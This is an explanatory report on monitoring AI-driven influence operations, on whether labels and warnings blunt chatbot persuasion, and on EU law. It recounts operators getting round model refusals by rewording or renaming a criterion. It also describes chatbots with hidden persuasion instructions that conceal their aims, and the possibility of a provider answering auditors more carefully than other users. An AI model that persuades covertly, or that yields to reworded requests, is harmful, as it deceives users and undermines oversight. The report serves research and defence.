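| Social platform | Accounts, devices, posts and audience figures | The operator's plans and clients | More tracking and identity checks for everyone |
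| Encrypted messaging service | Who contacts whom, and messages that users report | All other messages | Scanning of everyone's messages |
| Outside researcher | Public posts and a chatbot's answers to test questions | Private messages and most company data | Strangers study people who never agreed to it |
| Government | Intelligence, and records it can legally demand | Much of what happens abroad | State surveillance of political speech |
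| Person addressed | Their own conversation | The hidden instructions, the sponsor and what others were told | Small if they choose to share it |

### How AI developers investigate

Developers are often the first to see an influence operation. Anthropic points out that a social network usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas an operator may use Claude beforehand to plan the campaign and choose its targets. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and investigators then look for related accounts and search the internet for the content they produced. They ban the accounts and pass identifying details to other companies. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations it described in September 2026 through its own detection or investigations. It found the other two after tips, one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI.

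A single request rarely reveals that a user is running an influence campaign. For example, a Kenyan operator who ordered political tweets in batches of 50 used the same template to advertise shops. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) therefore describes looking for patterns in an operator's behavior instead of judging each exchange separately.

Investigators at an AI company can sometimes trace posts that its model didn't write. After ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the user asked it to polish a progress report that mentioned an unusual hashtag. OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, in posts that didn't appear to come from ChatGPT. The hashtag often appeared beside the same memes, and most of the accounts were created in late October 2025. One of the X accounts had insulted the Chinese dissident Li Ying that January,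 which tied the campaign to older harassment.

An operator's office work can reveal more than its propaganda. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. One of them involved a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local staff who didn't know whom they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Software that looks for AI-written text would not have flagged that research.

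A developer sees the most when its model conducts the conversation. The operators linked to the MEK used Claude for live chats with an Iranian activist's contacts, so Anthropic could learn about exchanges that left no public trace. A developer can also read the system prompt, which is the most direct evidence of stealth persuasion. But the activist's contacts never agreed to have an American company examine their messages, and some could be in danger if those messages leaked. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts, which protects confidential information but leaves investigators with few records to review.

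### What threat reports can show

A company's threat report is good evidence of what an operator asked for and fairly good evidence of how the operator worked. It is weaker evidence of results, because many of the figures come from operators' reports to bosses or clients they want to impress. OpenAI says it cannot prove or disprove everything in the Chinese status reports, partly because only the social platforms have the evidence for some of the claims.

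The published cases are also unrepresentative. An operation appears only if it used the reporting company's model and the company noticed it and chose to write about it. Careless operators are easier to notice, so more disciplined ones may be missing from the reports. For example, the Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in their chats.

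Anthropic also picks its most notable cases to publish. It disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, so their small readership doesn't show what they would have achieved otherwise.

Counts of cases are even harder to interpret. Scripps News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024. The total includes scams and hacking, and nobody knows how many networks OpenAI missed. A rise in the total could come from more operations, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

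### How operations leave a developer's view

When an operator uses several models, each developer sees only part of the work. One operator, a supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League, had Claude write about 1,500 image prompts. Claude can't generate images, so Anthropic assumes another company's model made them. Many of the networks in OpenAI's October 2025 report combined ChatGPT with Claude or DeepSeek. Some operators also reached Claude through third-party services that masked their IP addresses, which makes it harder to link accounts.

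A banned operator may move elsewhere. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT, and Anthropic found the operation on Claude as well. Tips like this can work when both companies host their own models.

AI companies can't see the prompts when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that actors are already moving to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Mali's government, for example, ran its surveillance platform locally on other models. Klein was discussing surveillance, but propagandists could switch just as easily. The Chinese status reports suggest that some already run their own models, although OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

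Nobody knows how much activity has moved to open-weight models. If bans drove half of all operators to them, the companies might report fewer cases while the number of operations stayed the same. But some operators prefer hosted models even when they have alternatives. The two Chinese operations that criticised American technology policy used an American model, and OpenAI says it can't tell why. Convenience or better English might explain the choice, but both advantages will shrink as open-weight models improve.

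An operator that runs its own model still has to publish its messages somewhere or send them to someone. As developers see less of this activity, more of the monitoring falls to the services that carry the messages.

### Social platforms and messaging services

Platforms can act without knowing whether an AI wrote anything. X suspended a network of accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data, and did so independently of OpenAI's investigation. Platforms also have the best figures on exposure because they know how many accounts saw each post.

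Operators study what platforms can detect and plan around it. A report that one Chinese team uploaded to ChatGPT described Facebook's advertising tools, recommendation systems and enforcement, and recommended creating backup accounts and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice they were coordinated. The Malaysian election platform made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly changed their cookies and IP addresses. The AI developers saw these plans, while the platforms saw only the accounts. Sharing information between companies is therefore valuable, but it gives more companies data about people who may be innocent.

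Platforms could see more by tracking devices more closely or demanding proof of identity. Either measure would burden ordinary users and be especially dangerous for dissidents who post under false names, a group these operations also target.

Messaging services see much less. With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use by default, only the people in a chat can read it. The service may still know who contacts whom and how often, which helps it catch an account that messages thousands of strangers. This information won't help much against an agent that talks over a long period to thirty people who think they know it. WhatsApp also receives the last few messages of a conversation when a user reports it, but people rarely report someone they consider a friend.

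To read more of what people send, an encrypted messaging service would have to scan messages on their phones before encrypting them. It would then be inspecting everyone's private conversations to find a small number of campaign operators, and because operators are rare, the scans would produce many false alarms. A government could later order the service to scan for other things.

Encryption doesn't stop members of a group chat from collecting its messages. An operator aligned with China collected messages in bulk from over 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to turn them into profiles of potential informants. Researchers could join groups and collect messages in the same way, but they would also be intruding on members' privacy.

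### What outside researchers have gained and lost

The main legal route to platform data is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must give qualifying researchers access to public data, such as posts and the number of reactions to them. Researchers can also apply for data that isn't public, such as how a recommendation system treated a set of accounts. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of an American election would not normally qualify.

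Researchers apply for non-public data through a national regulator. For Meta, TikTok and X, this is the Irish regulator, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. This route opened only in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

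Access to public data has existed for longer, but companies have not always provided it willingly. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. That December, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers.

Even when Article 40 works well, it leaves out much of the data that matters for monitoring persuasive agents. It applies to an AI assistant only if the Commission has designated the service as a very large platform or search engine. It doesn't give access to encrypted messages that the service itself can't read, or to records from a model on the operator's own computer. To learn what people discuss with assistants, outsiders mostly depend on summaries that developers choose to publish, such as Anthropic's figures on election conversations,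 and they can't check these against the original chats.

Researchers have lost access to several sources of platform data. X ended free bulk access to its data in 2023, and in the same year Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive that many academic studies relied on. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers. These losses make it harder for outsiders to test whether accounts are coordinating.

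There is a case for some restrictions on data access, because even public data can reveal more than people meant to share. The Zurich team, for example, profiled Reddit users from comments anyone could read. Vetting researchers limits this risk but slows work during an election campaign. Some discoveries don't depend on platform data, though. All Eyes on Wagner traced the Central African radio station's funding through investigative reporting and helped Anthropic confirm who was involved.

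### Asking a chatbot the same questions every day

Researchers don't need a company's permission to question its chatbot. In an audit, they ask the same questions at regular intervals and compare the answers, as the MIT team did during the 2024 presidential campaign. An audit can catch changes that affect all users, such as an edited system prompt, a model update or newly planted web pages. It shows when the answers changed, but usually not why. It also creates a record that the company can't later revise.

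Chatbots vary their wording from one answer to the next, so small changes are easy to miss. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers favour one side of an issue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, an auditor needs about 400 answers from before the change and 400 from after it. Detecting a rise to 52% takes about 9,800 each time. (This assumes that each answer is independent. Repeating one question thousands of times would give a precise result about that question only.)

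Even a very large audit can miss persuasion that is tailored to each user. In the eight-week field experiment, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income. An auditor who pooled conversations from supporters' and opponents' accounts might have found about as many arguments for the policy as against it and concluded that the assistant was neutral. To find the pattern, the auditor would have needed separate accounts for supporters and opponents, and a reason to suspect that the assistant treated them differently.

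The steering is also hard to detect because the mentions are rare. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of the steered conversations, so an auditor who held 100 similar conversations would expect three or four mentions, which could easily look like chance.

Replies may also depend on a user's location or on what the assistant remembers about them, and a new test account has no history for it to remember. Many audits, including the Demos test of Russian propaganda, use a version of the model that may differ from the public app. A provider that wanted to hide something could recognise an auditor's repeated questions and answer them more carefully than other users' questions.

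Auditors can build up test accounts over months, each with its own opinions and habits. They can also ask volunteers to donate their real chat histories. Donated chats are better evidence of what assistants tell people, but volunteers may not be typical users, and a year of conversations with an assistant is an unusually intimate record to share.

### Governments and the people addressed

Governments can demand evidence that everyone else has to ask for. The US investigation of the Russian bot farm established who had developed and funded it, which no platform could have learned from its own data. But governments can't search an operator's offices abroad, and they often keep what they know secret.

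The United States has also cut back its own monitoring. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and two months later the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. France, by contrast, created Viginum in 2021, an agency that looks for foreign interference in publicly accessible content. This restriction limits the intrusion but means the agency cannot see private conversations.

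Monitoring harms privacy most when the state does it. Anthropic found that an Iranian unit had used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and choose 39 opposition accounts to watch. Chinese officials used it to score posts by political sensitivity. Software that searches political posts for covert personas would work in much the same way, so its effect on free speech depends heavily on who controls it and which rules they follow.

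The person addressed can see the whole conversation, which most investigators can't, but lacks context. The Iranian activist's contacts could read every message but apparently didn't know what was writing to them. Someone who uses a steered assistant can't compare its answers with those given to other people. User reports are therefore most useful when someone collects many of them and looks for the same unusual argument in each.

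### What developers' own rules cover

Developers restrict persuasion through usage policies for customers and through safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company will test for. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of those capabilities in its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023. It also tested whether its models could write more persuasive arguments than people on r/ChangeMyView, and published the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

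In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its guidelines for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't say which of these criteria persuasion did not meet. The last seems most likely, since opinions usually change gradually and can change back. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

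OpenAI has since returned to the risk in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. It defines three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks (cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control) but none for manipulation, where it calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often deals with these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

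This argument has some merit. Most documented operations failed because they couldn't find an audience, and no test before release can measure whether an operation will find one. But OpenAI can monitor only the models it hosts. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, that anyone can run privately. For models like these, testing before release is the developer's last chance to find and address a problem.

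In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). This threshold covers models whose manipulative abilities could cause severe harm if misused. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes it, although Google DeepMind (2026) calls it exploratory. The company also runs experiments with human participants to measure how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries to. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework as a whole still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

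Neither framework stops a model from arguing for a policy when someone asks it to. In the first round of the benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, all four models did the persuasion task in every conversation. This wasn't necessarily a failure, because arguing against a higher minimum wage is legitimate and a model can't easily distinguish a university experiment from a political campaign. OpenAI's restriction on campaigning depends on who is using the model and why, so enforcing it usually requires investigating the account.

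Models refuse more extreme requests, but operators often get around the refusal. When Claude identified a Malaysian dossier as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued building the platform. The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score journalists partly on their politics. When Claude objected, the operator gave the criterion a neutral name and kept using it.

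Instructions from the company that deploys a model may not help much either. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) told GPT-4o in its system prompt not to produce propaganda, then asked it to write propaganda. Their detector still classified 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, about the same as without the instruction. Fine-tuning worked better, as Llama 3.1 produced much less propaganda after they trained it to prefer neutral articles over propagandistic ones.

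That result is weak evidence about persuasion by argument. The detector was trained on propaganda articles, which tend to use devices such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear, while the most persuasive agents in the *Science* study relied on many factual claims. A model could stop using those devices and still be very persuasive. And because Llama is open-weight, anyone who downloads the retrained version can train it to produce propaganda again.

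## Do labels, warnings and training protect people?

Telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. Warning them that it may be trying to change their minds works better, and in two 2026 studies such warnings roughly halved the AI's effect on political opinions. But warnings can also make people resist accurate information, and operators of covert campaigns have no reason to include them in their messages.

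Suppose a drinks manufacturer's chatbot argues against a sugar tax. Its users could be told that it is an AI, that it is trying to change their minds, that a drinks company is paying for it, or that it cites only the evidence against the tax. Researchers have tested all four kinds of notice, but often in combination, so it is hard to tell which ones worked.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

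*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

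Labels did not reduce persuasion in live conversation either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner during it. The label added little information, since at least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

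A label could matter more when people would otherwise take the AI for a person, but the evidence is divided. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and other beliefs by about 5. The results did not differ significantly between people who thought they were talking to an AI and people who had been told it was an "expert".

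In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 7 points when participants knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 when the same chatbot posed as a person, such as a journalist. Participants also rated the chatbot as more neutral when it posed as a person. The researchers suggest that people are warier of AI on health, and perhaps warier of it in general than they used to be. But they left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so the true gap is smaller if those people were harder to persuade.

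Earlier studies also disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But such judgements are a poor guide to whether people change their minds. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), a chatbot asked 790 people for donations, and their beliefs about its identity mattered more than the identity shown on screen.

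### Telling people that it is trying to persuade them

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the AI label plus the chatbot's goal and part of its instructions, including the one not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no notice, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller rise in support.

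A more general warning may also help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can be wrong or one-sided and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the model's persuasive effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale.

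In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 contested issues with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, though the interval just includes zero. A specific warning, which also included the side the AI would take, reduced it by 3.5 points. The experiment could have missed a difference of about 3 points between the two warnings.

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). That is a reduction of about 2 points, compared with nearly 7 in the British experiment, probably partly because Orchinik and Rand's chatbots moved people less to begin with. The result for the general warning is still more useful, because anyone can give such a warning without knowing a particular chatbot's instructions.

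### Telling people who is paying

The most detailed test of sponsorship is a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The software randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

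| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

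People named the books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Disclosure lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study's standard errors imply an interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have helped a little, but most of the chatbot's effect on people's choices remained. Even with a warning and labels, many people failed to identify which books the chatbot was promoting.

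Concealment reduced the shop's sales of sponsored books more than disclosure did. To stay subtle, the models personalised their pitches less and described the other books more even-handedly. People using these models still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as people using the search engine, and only 14.6% of the models' users reported noticing any bias.

A "Sponsored" label next to one book doesn't show users that the chatbot is describing the other four less favorably, which helps explain why the labels did so little. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also described the others flatly or added caveats, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book.

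People also had little reason to resist. The software had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as the rest on average, and few participants would have had firm opinions about them. When the researchers later told participants everything and again offered them $1 instead of the book, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen the labels.

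Advertising in real assistants is mostly easier to spot. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that companies' documentation generally describes labelled advertisements visually separate from the assistant's answer. ChatGPT, for example, may show some users advertisements below its replies. People can skip these advertisements more easily than they can avoid a bias in the answer itself.

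### Pointing out tactics and teaching people about AI

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the largest reduction in persuasion. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and these participants could open the tags to see the tactic and the hidden motive. The beliefs of those who got the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for those without them.

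This 78% reduction came from naming the tactics, the motive and the intent together, so it doesn't show the effect of naming the tactics alone. The software also took the tactics from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would not share. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text, two people agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. This kind of help is therefore not yet reliable against a hostile operator's chatbot.

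Teaching people beforehand avoids that problem. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a game in which players act as a language model in training and see examples of how models learn to persuade. The 274 participants either played it or watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them to give to charity, pressed them for money without naming a cause, or recommended a hotel. Its odds of success were 42% lower among players, but the uncertainty interval runs from 4% to 65%. Success rates were lower in all three situations, including the charity appeal.

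### Do warned people also resist accurate claims?

That last result raises the possibility that training makes people harder to persuade of anything. Orchinik and Rand found that people's general trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale after the warning, which wasn't statistically significant (interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). This is mildly reassuring, but they didn't test whether people became less willing to believe accurate claims.

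In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether warning people about a chatbot's political bias makes it less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had GPT-4.1 argue truthfully against it. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced the correction's effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 22% of those who saw this version abandoned it completely, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. Trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly.

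A warning can make accurate information less persuasive. A politician could exploit this by calling a chatbot biased when it contradicts their claims. The warnings, topics and chatbots here differed from those in Orchinik and Rand's study, so the gap between the 28% here and the 48% there doesn't show that people resist falsehoods more than truths. A better test would give people the same warning before either an accurate conversation or a misleading one.

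The experiment also suggests that naming a political sponsor could have a larger effect than labelling a book. Voters often have strong feelings about parties and companies, so learning who sponsors a chatbot can change how they treat everything it tells them.

### Why an argument can survive a notice

A real study on sugar taxes is equally good evidence whether a person or a chatbot cites it, so knowing that an AI is speaking gives the listener no particular reason to doubt the study. This fits the finding by Boissin and colleagues that the same arguments worked equally well whether they were described as coming from a person or an AI.

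Knowing that the speaker wants to persuade is different, because it gives listeners a reason to suspect that the speaker has left out evidence. But it doesn't tell them what that evidence is, so a sensible listener can only guess how much to discount what they heard. That may be why about half of the effect remained even after people had read the chatbot's instructions.

### What disclosure can still achieve

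Disclosure can also help hold campaigns accountable for their methods. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Both differences were about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI label alone had no such effect. Journalists and regulators can also check a public statement of the campaign's sponsor and goal, although its reliability depends on the operator who writes it.

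Disclosure also lets people decline the conversation, which these experiments could hardly measure because they paid people to take part. Of the 1,025 people who reached a notice in the British experiment, only 15 left before the chat began. A voter who gets an unwanted text can delete it. An AI label could therefore still reduce a campaign's influence by reducing how many people start a conversation, even if it has no effect on how persuasive the conversation is.

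### Warnings against covert political campaigns

Covert operators will not label their personas, even if the law requires it. If honest campaigns are the only ones that disclose what their chatbots are trying to do, they could lose about half of their persuasive effect, while covert campaigns would lose none.

Schools, platforms and election officials could give general warnings without the operator's help. But in the warning experiments, people read the warning just before talking to something they knew was an AI. Someone who believes they are chatting with a fellow voter has no obvious reason to apply the warning, and people rarely recognise an AI that is told to pass as human. If the finding by Ballot and colleagues holds for politics, posing as a person would also make the AI more persuasive. Each warning experiment covered a single session, so the results don't show whether a warning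 still works weeks later or whether people ignore it after seeing it repeatedly.

The shopping results are a poor guide to how people will vote. People have little at stake when choosing between unfamiliar books, whereas many voters have settled views and loyalties, and eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income barely changed opinions. A low-profile contest, such as a judicial race, is a closer political parallel. An assistant that described one candidate warmly and the others flatly could sway a voter's choice without making a false claim, and Salvi and colleagues give good reason to think most people wouldn't notice.

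## What do existing laws forbid or require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans AI persuasion as such. EU law requires AI systems to disclose that they are AI, bans manipulation that causes significant harm, and requires the largest platforms and AI developers to manage risks to elections. US federal law mostly governs who pays for political messages, how they reach people's phones and whether a foreign power is behind them. Foreign operators break several of these laws but are hard to punish. The laws may not prohibit a company from biasing its own assistant without telling users.

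### The EU's rules and their start dates

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, takes effect in stages. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed some of these stages. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status |
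|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act's disclosure duties, Article 50 | Apply since 2 August 2026, except that older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
| AI Act's rules for systems meant to influence votes | Apply from December 2027, after a delay |
| AI Act's duties for the largest general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine companies since 2 August 2026 |
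| Digital Services Act's risk duties for very large platforms | Apply since August 2023 for the first platforms |
| Political advertising regulation | Applies since 10 October 2025 |

The AI Act divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it professionally. If a political party rents a texting bot, the vendor is the provider and the party is the deployer. A party that builds its own bot is both. Organisations outside the EU have the same duties if they direct their system's output at people in the EU.

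### The ban on harmful manipulation

To enforce Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish four things:

1. someone put an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it;
2. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. these techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to;
4. the distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

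The first is usually easy to show. The ban applies to providers and deployers alike, and it has no exception for open-source systems.

The AI Act doesn't define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, so the best guide is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, for example by exploiting cognitive biases. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, as when a chatbot imitates someone's friend. This applies even if nobody intended the deception. The European Commission generally excuses accidental errors if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, but not for systems meant for sensitive contexts such as elections.

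Material distortion means that a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator only has to show that this is likely. It normally considers the average member of the group affected, but it can look at particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised. The Commission draws here on consumer law. The EU's Court of Justice has held under that law that a trader can present even accurate information in a misleading way, so paltering could count.

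To prove distortion, the regulator would have to show that the technique impaired people's judgement. An experiment in which a chatbot moved opinions by 10 points would not be enough, because people also change their minds when they hear good arguments, and the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet in political cases. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and accepts that wider harm to society can add to these. A regulator weighs how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) considers changed votes, unrest and altered election results, and doubts that any of them clearly qualifies as significant harm. It also says that proving that an AI system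 contributed to them would be very difficult.

If a drinks manufacturer's chatbot argues accurately against a sugar tax without naming its sponsor, it is probably lawful under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The secrecy counts against the company, because the European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims. But the ban also requires significant harm, and a vote against a tax does not obviously cause that to the voter or anyone else. The ban applies much more clearly to a chatbot that encourages suicide or sells fraudulent investments.

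National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission says in its guidelines that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are so severe. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the ban.

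### The duty to reveal an AI

Article 50 applies without proof of harm. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The only exception relevant here is when this would already be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

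Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission (2026) confirms in its guidelines that this duty covers AI bots on social networks. It also wants AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting, which would expose a hidden sponsor. This second demand may not survive a legal challenge because it goes beyond Article 50(1). The guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved their content in July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready.

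A campaign can avoid the duty by having staff properly review and send what the AI drafts, because the voter is then corresponding with a person. It is not enough that someone could step in. But checking every message would remove much of the labour saving that makes AI conversation attractive.

Researchers who build a system solely to study whether people can tell AI from humans also don't have to tell those people that it is AI. An experiment in the EU like the one on r/ChangeMyView might therefore comply with Article 50, but it would still have to meet ethical standards and data protection law.

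Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and earlier ones by 2 December. The duty applies to complete systems, so it doesn't cover an open-weight model on its own. Anyone who builds a persuasive agent around such a model becomes a provider and must mark its output, although covert operators won't comply.

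Deployers have to label deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't have to label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Platforms that merely carry other people's AI content are not deployers, so the Commission can only encourage them to preserve labels.

### Campaign chatbots as high-risk systems

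From December 2027, the AI Act will treat systems intended to influence votes as "high-risk". They will remain legal, but providers will have to assess and manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. Such a chatbot counts as high-risk regardless of who deploys it or whether it changes any votes.

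Whether an AI system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on the purpose its provider specifies. The high-risk rules are meant to make legitimate products safer, so the European Commission leaves foreign manipulation to other laws. A party that openly offers a campaign chatbot will therefore have more paperwork, but covert operators won't register their systems.

General assistants may also count as voter advice tools. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude those with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* infers that an assistant without such safeguards could count, but criticises the draft for not stating this as a clear rule. This matters for assistants like Claude and ChatGPT, which have recommended candidates to American voters who pressed them. The Commission is due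 to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Duties of the largest AI developers and platforms

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. It names four risks to assess, which explains why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same four. One is harmful manipulation, which the code defines as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

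This definition is broader than the ban in Article 5, because a developer has to consider the risk before anyone suffers harm. But signatories to the code largely choose their own thresholds. Meta declined to sign but must still meet the underlying legal duties.

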